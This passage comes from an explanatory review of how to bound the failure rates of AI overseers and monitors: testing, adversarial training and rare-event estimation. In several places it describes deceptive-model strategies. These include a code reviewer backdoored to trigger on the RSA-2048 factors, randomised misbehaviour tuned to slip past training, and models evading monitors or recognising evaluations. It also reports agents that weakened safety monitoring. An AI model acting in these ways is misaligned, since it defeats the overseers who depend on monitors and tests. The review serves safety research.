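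Judges tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues prompt the model several times with examples of different people's preferences and measure its confidence as the average probability it gives to its verdict. They also try cheaper judges first. Each case starts with Mistral-7B and moves to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, only if the previous judge isn't confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the case gets no verdict.

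On comparisons of chatbot answers, with δ = 10%, the cascade met its target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It decided 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 decided 17.5% of those. On summaries, with a 90% target, the cascade decided 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold based on the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper limit, met the 90% target in fewer than half of the splits.

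Jung and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the cases on which the cascade gives no verdict. If people had to decide those cases, they would review about 368,000 of a million chatbot comparisons at the 85% target. These cases would also be harder than average. In a separate test, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the cascade left undecided, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. The guarantee also does not protect against mistakes that most people share, because its standard is human agreement.

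The theorem assumes that calibration cases come from the same distribution as later ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another, the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging, but none of those models was trying to exploit the judge.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Learning by trial and error is too dangerous in a high-stakes setting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions or outside help.

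Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor it can ask for the action they would take. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If that situation is within a distance ε of the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what they would do and remembers the answer.

The guarantee rests on an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's choice from a situation at distance r, instead of the mentor's choice for the present one, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lr, for some constant L. Mistakes in familiar situations can therefore add only a little risk. If R is a limit on the expected number of times that the agent's own choice would differ from the mentor's, the total added risk satisfies

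added risk ≤ LεR.

This guarantee covers the whole run rather than the average loss per decision. If ε is chosen to suit the length of the run, the total added risk approaches zero as the run gets longer. Unlike Overman and Bayati's system, the agent doesn't need to observe any losses. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, so the learning method doesn't use that probability.

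When the agent passes a case to the mentor, the theorem guarantees that it does what the mentor would do. The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, not with a perfect decision-maker, so the mentor's mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent with a careless mentor can satisfy the theorem and still cause a catastrophe.

The mentor's share of the decisions falls towards zero over time, but very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. Halving ε halves the bound on added risk but can multiply the number of requests by up to 2ⁿ, where n is how many numbers describe a situation. For n = 10, that is a factor of 1,024. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues use, the number of requests over T decisions grows roughly as

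T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions require about 32,000 requests if n = 1, 534,000 if n = 10 and 934,000 if n = 100. The bound on added risk shrinks as slowly as the share of decisions that require a request. For n = 10, the power of T in the bound falls to 0.1 only after 10²² decisions.

The agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Real detectors are far from perfect, as Feng and colleagues' tests with harmless Swahili conversations showed. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of requests.

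### How much human review does a target need?

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured the human workload for 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer, at least on paper. If c is the share of verdicts that the company accepts without review, a their accuracy and h the reviewers' accuracy, then

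reliability = ca + (1 − c)h.

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the questions to choose the threshold that needed the least review, then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A policy qualified only if a 95% lower confidence limit on its reliability reached the target. Because reliability estimates from the first half tended to be too high, the researchers aimed five points above the target when choosing the threshold. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

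They assumed h was 90% rather than measuring it. The results below are for a target of 76% and include the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. Accuracy without review comes from the first half of the questions.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to reviewers | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69.0% |
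| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and no threshold short of full review was good enough. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of its verdicts to reviewers and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%.

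Training might make a system's uncertainty more useful. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems to use a fallback when it was unsure. On questions from other fields that had no proper answer, the model scored between 0.47 and 0.68 for abstaining at the right times, depending on its settings, while a standard model scored 0.59.

The guarantee from Chatrath and colleagues is an average over all cases, including those that people review, so it gives no assurance about any particular patient. It also depends on reviewers being as accurate as assumed. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the policy selects which cases reviewers see, so those cases may be harder than the rest. People also agreed less on the cases that Jung and colleagues' judges declined to judge, which suggests the same. If reviewers were right on 85% of the cases they received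 instead of 90%, GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify.

Higher targets leave the overseer very few cases to decide. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to human reviewers. No policy could meet a target above 90%, because the reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time.

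## What do tests and adversarial searches establish?

An overseer can pass a very large test without a single failure and still fail in use. Suppose its true failure rate is p and the n test cases are independent. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so this happens at

p ≈ 3/n.

If an overseer passes n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n (the rule of three). An overseer with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, developers need three million trials without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. One failure in n trials raises the 95% limit to 4.7/n. If developers then fix the overseer, they have to start counting again, because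 the earlier trials tested the old version.

The true rate may be far below the limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, says regulators want companies to use the rule when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale. If 1,500 patients took the drug in trials and none had the side effect, the limit is one in 500, even if the true rate is one in 50,000. The paper warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

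### Which trials count?

Only trials of the kind the claim covers count toward the three million. If the claim is that the code reviewer misses at most one in a million flawed changes, each trial must be a flawed change. When one change in 100 is flawed, it takes 300 million changes to supply three million flawed ones.

If the people or models marking a test recognize only a share d of the failures, the limit from a test with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). That share can be low even when the markers have reference answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code, giving it the code and a reference answer for each analysis. The jury marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that people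 had judged incorrect. With d = 4/34, the limit is about 25/n.

In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a false claim that certain characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The error couldn't occur because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same character. Under a stricter marking scheme that required quotations from the code as evidence, the jury marked almost no analyses as correct. Two people given the same materials agreed with each other moderately well.

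Finally, the trials have to come from the same distribution as real use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a 2026 research roundup, reports that replaying conversations from real use measures misbehaviour more accurately. It also reports that models trained on text describing monitors or the design of evaluations evaded monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the rule of three bounds its failure rate in tests but not in real use.

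### When testing takes too long

Three million trials may be feasible for a code reviewer, but some reliability standards are much stricter. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers an aircraft system that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

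Developers can give an AI overseer test inputs faster than it receives inputs in practice, and Butler and Finelli agreed that this helps. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But to match the reactor standard, the overseer that judges a million queries a day may fail only once in 3.65 trillion queries. By the rule of three, a test would need about 11 trillion trials without a failure, equal to 30,000 years of the overseer's normal work, and someone would have to grade every one.

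Fixing each failure as it turns up doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed its bugs. They fitted a trend in which each fix divided the rate by about four. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that affects one input in 10¹⁴ takes about 10¹⁴ inputs to find. Across the six programs in the study, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

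Combining several programs doesn't help either, unless engineers can show that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. To confirm that two overseers fail together less than once in a trillion cases, a company would need as many clean trials as it would to confirm that rate for a single overseer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence: testing, records of past fixes, redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining these supported stronger claims than any one of them alone, but the claims were often still several orders of magnitude weaker than needed.

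Other authors have often cited the article for a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said they had never proposed a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, but they stood by their basic argument. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which made it more important to know whether the test equipment and the marking of results could be trusted.

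### What earlier evidence can add

Clean trials are more convincing if there was already good reason to expect few failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After n clean trials, the probability of at least one failure in the next m decisions is then

m/(n + m + 1).

After three million clean trials, an overseer that judges a million queries a day has a 25% chance of failing on its first day. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 million clean trials.

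Earlier evidence can replace some of those trials. If the company's knowledge of how the overseer was built counts as n₀ clean trials, the probability becomes m/(n + n₀ + m + 1). With three million real trials, n₀ has to be 96 million to reach the same 1%, and the formula provides no way to justify such a number.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested using careful design and proofs as a different kind of evidence. These are meant to remove every fault, so they bear on the chance that a system is perfect rather than on how often an imperfect one fails. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of being perfect before testing and, if it is imperfect, every failure rate is equally likely. After 999 trials without a failure, the chance that it is imperfect falls to 0.1%, so the chance that it ever fails is at most 0.1%.

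This result depends heavily on how often imperfect overseers fail. If they all fail once in a million cases, nearly all of them pass 999 trials, and the chance of imperfection stays close to 50%. A short program that checks a schedule is also much more likely to be perfect than a language model that reviews code.

The earlier evidence may be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Suppose the claimed failure rate is one in a billion per decision, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 10,000. The overall probability of failure per decision is then about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed rate.

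### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, most random trials don't find any. Importance sampling draws risky cases more often, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Adversarial training aims to improve the overseer rather than estimate its failure rate. A searcher looks for inputs on which the overseer fails, developers retrain the overseer on them, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes a formal setting in which an agent takes part in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A single catastrophic transcript in real use counts as complete failure. The agent's performance therefore has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

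Christiano assumes that during training, an oracle can determine whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. There isn't time to consult it in real use. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them. Christiano also assumes that at least one way of acting never leads to catastrophe, whatever happens.

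With unlimited calls to the oracle, developers could run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever they found a catastrophe, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. Christiano notes that this process provably ends if the agent is a competent learner. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially with episode length, so the search is infeasible.

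He therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a game. For the code reviewer, an adversary would write changes, the reviewer would accept or reject them, and a team of engineers with plenty of time would act as the oracle. The adversary gets a reward of +1 for a catastrophe and −1 otherwise. The reviewer trains on each catastrophe, and it handles a real change once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

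The rule of three also applies to this game if neither player is learning. If the adversary then fails 300 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. That limit covers only changes written by this adversary, not those written by another attacker or an unusual change by an honest programmer.

Christiano raised this objection himself in 2018. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching finds 23 failures, and a thousand times as much searching finds only ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will probably produce kinds of failure that the searcher never found. Without a formal proof that no catastrophic input exists, a search that finds none can't rule one out.

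His suggestions all make the adversary's job easier. Developers could give the adversary tools for understanding the overseer's internals, or use amplification to make the adversary more capable. They could also simplify the overseer's inputs so that realistic ones are easier to fake. Or they could let the adversary alter the overseer's internal computation directly, but they would need to limit these changes, since an adversary with too much control could make any system fail.

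### Inputs that nobody can construct

Even a very capable searcher can't trigger some failures. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A deceptive code reviewer could behave perfectly until a change contained those two primes, then accept any security hole. The reviewer could recognize the primes with one multiplication, but the searcher can't write such a change without factoring the number. If someone published the factors years later, anyone could trigger the failure.

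In relaxed adversarial training, the searcher only has to describe a dangerous input, for example "a change that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input. An amplified version of the model, perhaps with people involved, examines the model's internals and estimates whether it would behave unacceptably on such an input. Training then penalizes the model based on this estimate, even though nobody has produced the input.

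Christiano set two conditions for this to work. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if a model would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because every model would fail on them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes handling these by weighting each description by how likely it is to come true in use.

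The reply replaces the problem of finding inputs with the problem of understanding the model. The examiner has to predict behaviour in situations it can't sample, and the model must not be able to fool it. Because the examiner is built from the model, a deceptive model might also corrupt the examination. One suggested remedy is to build the examiner from an earlier version of the model that developers already trust.

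Looking for a trigger doesn't help if the model misbehaves at random. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well with probability q at each step. It wants to get through n training steps without misbehaving and then misbehave at least once in m steps of use, so it chooses q to maximize

qⁿ(1 − qᵐ).

With the best choice, its chance of misbehaving in use is m/(n + m), where n is the number of training steps and m is the number of decisions it makes in use. For three million training steps and a million decisions, that is 25%, the same as under the uniform prior.

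### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Daniel Ziegler, who led an early experiment on adversarial training at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, matched each of these two strategies to a kind of test in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said adversarial searches are used to find a model that waits for a clear sign that training is over, and random tests to find one that fails rarely and unpredictably.

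Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used both tests and adversarial searches in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any new physical injury, a simple stand-in for catastrophe. A second, smaller model acted as the overseer by scoring each proposed sentence for injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one scored low enough.

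The team first trained this classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, and people checked the results.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements.

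After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the added examples.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

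The random test couldn't have detected a modest improvement. With two misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 0.26%, about three times the measured 0.08%. The low rate came mostly from a strict threshold, which rejected any sentence that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. The strictness did little harm here because the system could write another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A code reviewer that rejected a quarter of harmless changes would be much more disruptive.

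Adversarial training made failures harder to find. The final classifier also caught more of the passages written to fool earlier versions. Passages that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier ones too, so most of its weaknesses were left over from earlier versions. But at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. In Christiano's example, each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, so fixing a single failure would increase the search time by the same factor as adversarial training did.

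The remaining failures initially looked mild. In a sample of ten passages that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. Then a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that its original announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but theirs still failed on random samples. They suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks, which would not make it safer on other inputs.

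Redwood didn't regard the experiment as proof that adversarial training can't work, because they saw several ways to do better. The instructions rewarded contractors for getting the lowest possible score, so they wrote borderline cases, which left few extreme ones for training the classifier. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The models may also have been too small to learn from the examples.

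Another weakness of the task as a model of catastrophe was that the classifier could let an injury through just because it misunderstood the sentence, which is a benign failure. The team thought later experiments should use catastrophes that require skill, since a capable model could avoid those simply by not attempting them.

### What tests say about monitors in use

The results of more recent tests of safety classifiers also depend on the choice of inputs, so none of them is a general detection rate. The Google DeepMind probe that caught nearly all cyberattack requests in long prompts missed many that were spread over several turns or rewritten as stories. Feng and colleagues' guard model caught most of one unfamiliar kind of failure and none of another.

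A company needs such a rate to interpret a quiet monitor. Suppose there are H harmful transcripts, the monitor reads a random share s of all traffic, and it recognizes each harmful transcript it reads with probability d. If these events are independent, all H escape with probability

(1 − sd)ᴴ.

Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on H when the monitor has found nothing. Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of one kind of internal traffic, according to the commentary on its August 2026 risk report. If d were 80%, up to about 1,870 harmful transcripts could have gone unnoticed. At the 0.02% rate that applied to some other traffic, the limit would be about 18,700. If the monitor read everything with the same d, it would miss both of two harmful transcripts only 4% of the time.

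The 80% is an illustration, and the calculation doesn't hold if harmful transcripts share a feature that the monitor can't recognize. Anthropic's figures measure the share of traffic examined, while DeepMind's measure how often a probe recognized particular attacks in a test, so multiplying them wouldn't give either company's detection rate. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that much of what Anthropic disclosed in its August report was not required.

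OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce in research, but its 30-minute target for alerts applies only to how quickly staff hear about problems the monitors find. Its tests on replayed incidents come closer to measuring detection, but they cover only situations someone had already noticed.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity might catch problems that don't appear in its written output. The 2026 research roundup describes a tool that translates this activity into readable text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed that the model had recognized an evaluation without saying so. Relaxed adversarial training would need this sort of insight to predict a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce.

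Such tools now form the basis of some of Anthropic's production monitors. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even a thoroughly tested monitor protects only while it is running. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

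## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but by the rule of three, making that limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. To measure much rarer failures, researchers have to learn more from each trial or find a substitute for trials.

The quantity they want to know depends on three things. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. (This C has nothing to do with the frequency ratio used earlier for distribution shift.) The target is

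P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is a random draw from D.

For the company with the code reviewer, M could be the coding model and the reviewer together, and D could be the company's usual mix of programming tasks. C could be an investigation that is too slow to run on every change and returns 1 if the reviewer accepted a change with a serious flaw.

Very small failure probabilities are worth estimating because distribution shift can make failures more common in use than under D. If no input is more than a million times as common in use as under D, a failure rate of one in a trillion under D implies a rate of at most one in a million in use.

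A failure can be rare because the input is rare or because the output is. A model with a failure rate of one in a million might fail every time on one task in a million, or it might fail on any task once in a million attempts. If Q(x) is the probability of a catastrophic output on input x, the quantity to estimate is the average of Q(x) over the input distribution D, which is the same in both cases. But searching for bad inputs can help only in the first case. In the second, every input has the same failure rate, so a user can cause a failure by repeating an ordinary request.

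The simplest estimate is the share of N random outputs that C flags. If the true probability is p, the standard error of this estimate is about √(p/N), so getting within 10% of a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million samples. Absolute error is a poor measure here because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, a guess of zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms when p is tiny. Its squared error is p², compared with about p/N for sampling, so sampling does worse than guessing zero whenever N is below 1/p.

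### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a substitute model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the target model and the substitute give to output y. After k draws from the substitute, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] C(yᵢ).

Suppose the target gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the substitute gives it with probability 0.2. Each time the substitute gives the answer, that counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 draws from the substitute, the answer should appear about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. In 500 draws from the target, there is a 95% chance that the answer never appears, and it would take 1.25 million draws to reach the same 9% standard error.

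The estimate is right on average if the substitute can produce everything the target can, but a bad substitute makes it unreliable. Suppose the target also gives a second harmful answer with probability 0.0003, raising the true risk to 0.0004, and the substitute gives that answer only once in 100,000 draws. In 99.5% of tests with 500 draws, the second answer never appears, and the estimate stays near 0.0001. In the rest, the estimate jumps above 6%, which brings the average up to the correct value. A developer who runs one test will probably get an estimate of about a quarter of the true risk, with no sign of a problem.

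Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built the substitute from the target model. They took the difference between the model's average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote, which made harmful answers more common. To keep the substitute close to the target, they could mix the two models' probabilities for each word or switch to the target partway through an answer. They used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

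The study began with direct sampling, putting 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to bypass the models' training. A fine-tuned judge model classified the answers as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one sample | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
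| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single sample was the model's most likely answer, so a standard test would have rated the last four models almost equally safe.

Some of the rise could come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 samples, even for a perfectly safe model. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's answers, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests. But its error rate might differ from model to model.

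Importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts on two of the models, and it reduced the number of samples needed by more when the behaviour was rarer.

Checking the estimates against direct sampling doesn't work much below a rate of one in 10,000, because direct sampling then finds almost no harmful answers. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples, a rate of 0.1%, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison the requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. Their estimates for individual requests go as low as five in a trillion, and nobody has checked estimates that low.

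An estimate for one request is a poor predictor of the risk from the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from just under one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 wordings. A developer therefore has to estimate risk over a distribution of requests, which brings back the problem of rare inputs.

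### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

F(τ) is hard to know when τ is higher than any risk in the test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for problems such as floods, relies on a regularity in many kinds of data: the largest values become rarer at a predictable rate as they increase. Suppose that, of 1,000 test requests, 100 have a risk above 0.001%, ten have a risk above 0.01% and one has a risk above 0.1%. If the trend continues, one request in 10,000 has a risk above 1%, and a set of 10,000 new requests would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

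Jones, Tong and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), and their forecasts held up for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Measuring the risk of each query by sampling would have taken too much compute, so they used a proxy, the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful text. A model could word a harmful answer in many other ways, so the proxy can differ greatly from the actual risk.

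Angell and colleagues used their own risk estimates instead. They pooled the 7,725 reworded requests, made a forecast from a random 30% and tested it on the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

A forecast of this kind also assumes that the worst cases are extreme versions of milder ones in the sample. The deceptive reviewer that misbehaves only when a change contains the factors of RSA-2048 would show no trend, because it reviews every other change perfectly.

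### Approaching the failure in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by breaking one rare event into several common ones. Their framework, RARETRAP, needs only a model's responses, so it works on closed models too. They applied it to two expensive kinds of malfunction, responses that run on far too long and responses that repeat themselves. For long responses, it works roughly like this:

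1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
2. Keep the prompts with the 100 longest responses. The shortest of these sets a threshold that 10% of prompts reach.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat the last two steps with ever higher thresholds until at least 10% of the responses reach the target length.

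Each threshold contributes a factor of 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last set reached the target of 6,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

from 3,700 responses. The same number of independent prompts would on average have produced fewer than one response that long.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four set-ups, running it five times in each. In every set-up, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons and have not validated the method on much rarer events.

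The prompts come from an artificial distribution. The framework draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" language model to turn them into 40 tokens, which need not resemble anything a user would type. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution and can change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and on 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Each figure applies only to its own prompt distribution, so neither estimates how often the model would produce outputs this long for real users. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions.

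Searching in stages works well for length because responses can be slightly too long or much too long. But severe failures of an overseer may not come in degrees. If a code reviewer either recognizes a kind of flaw or misses it completely, there may be no near misses to guide the search.

### Calculating instead of sampling

All of these methods need to produce some failures, or at least something close to them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding a single catastrophic input. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that, by studying the detector, researchers learn that it flags an output only if three conditions all hold. By studying the model and the inputs, they learn that the conditions are independent. If each holds with probability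 one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

As with panels of overseers, the calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If some unnoticed cause makes all three hold together once in a billion cases, the true probability is a billion times the estimate.

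For a neural network, the analysis would go layer by layer. It would start with the distribution of the inputs, approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations, use that to approximate the second layer's, and so on to the output. This can take little computation, as a single artificial neuron shows. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the input to such a neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling needs about 340,000 draws to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.001.

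*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an earlier account of this plan by the Alignment Research Center, reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. According to Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the network's internals did beat plain sampling on small transformers with one to four layers. The researchers then turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal.

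### The matching sampling principle

The goal depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has a method for estimating average behaviour from the network's structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computing time.

In symbols, let θ be the network's parameters and let M_θ(c, x) be its output, including the detector's verdict. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator G receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure, which can't be much longer than θ itself. It has to run in time

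O(Time(M_θ)/ε²),

which is about how long it takes to run the network on 1/ε² samples, and satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator gets roughly the time needed for 10,000 runs, and its squared error can be at most 1/10,000 of the variance of a single run. The context is included so that the explanation has to help with a question nobody knew in advance. Otherwise, the explanation could consist of the correct answer.

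G must also be "mechanistic". Without this condition the principle would be trivial, because random sampling satisfies all the others. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition, but uses the term to mean that the estimator deduces the average from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

Suppose a network takes ten-bit inputs, of which there are 1,024, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 of these inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampling estimator would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known results and leave the others at 0, for an average of 100/1,024, or about 0.1. It would move to 1 only if π contained a reason why the output is always 1.

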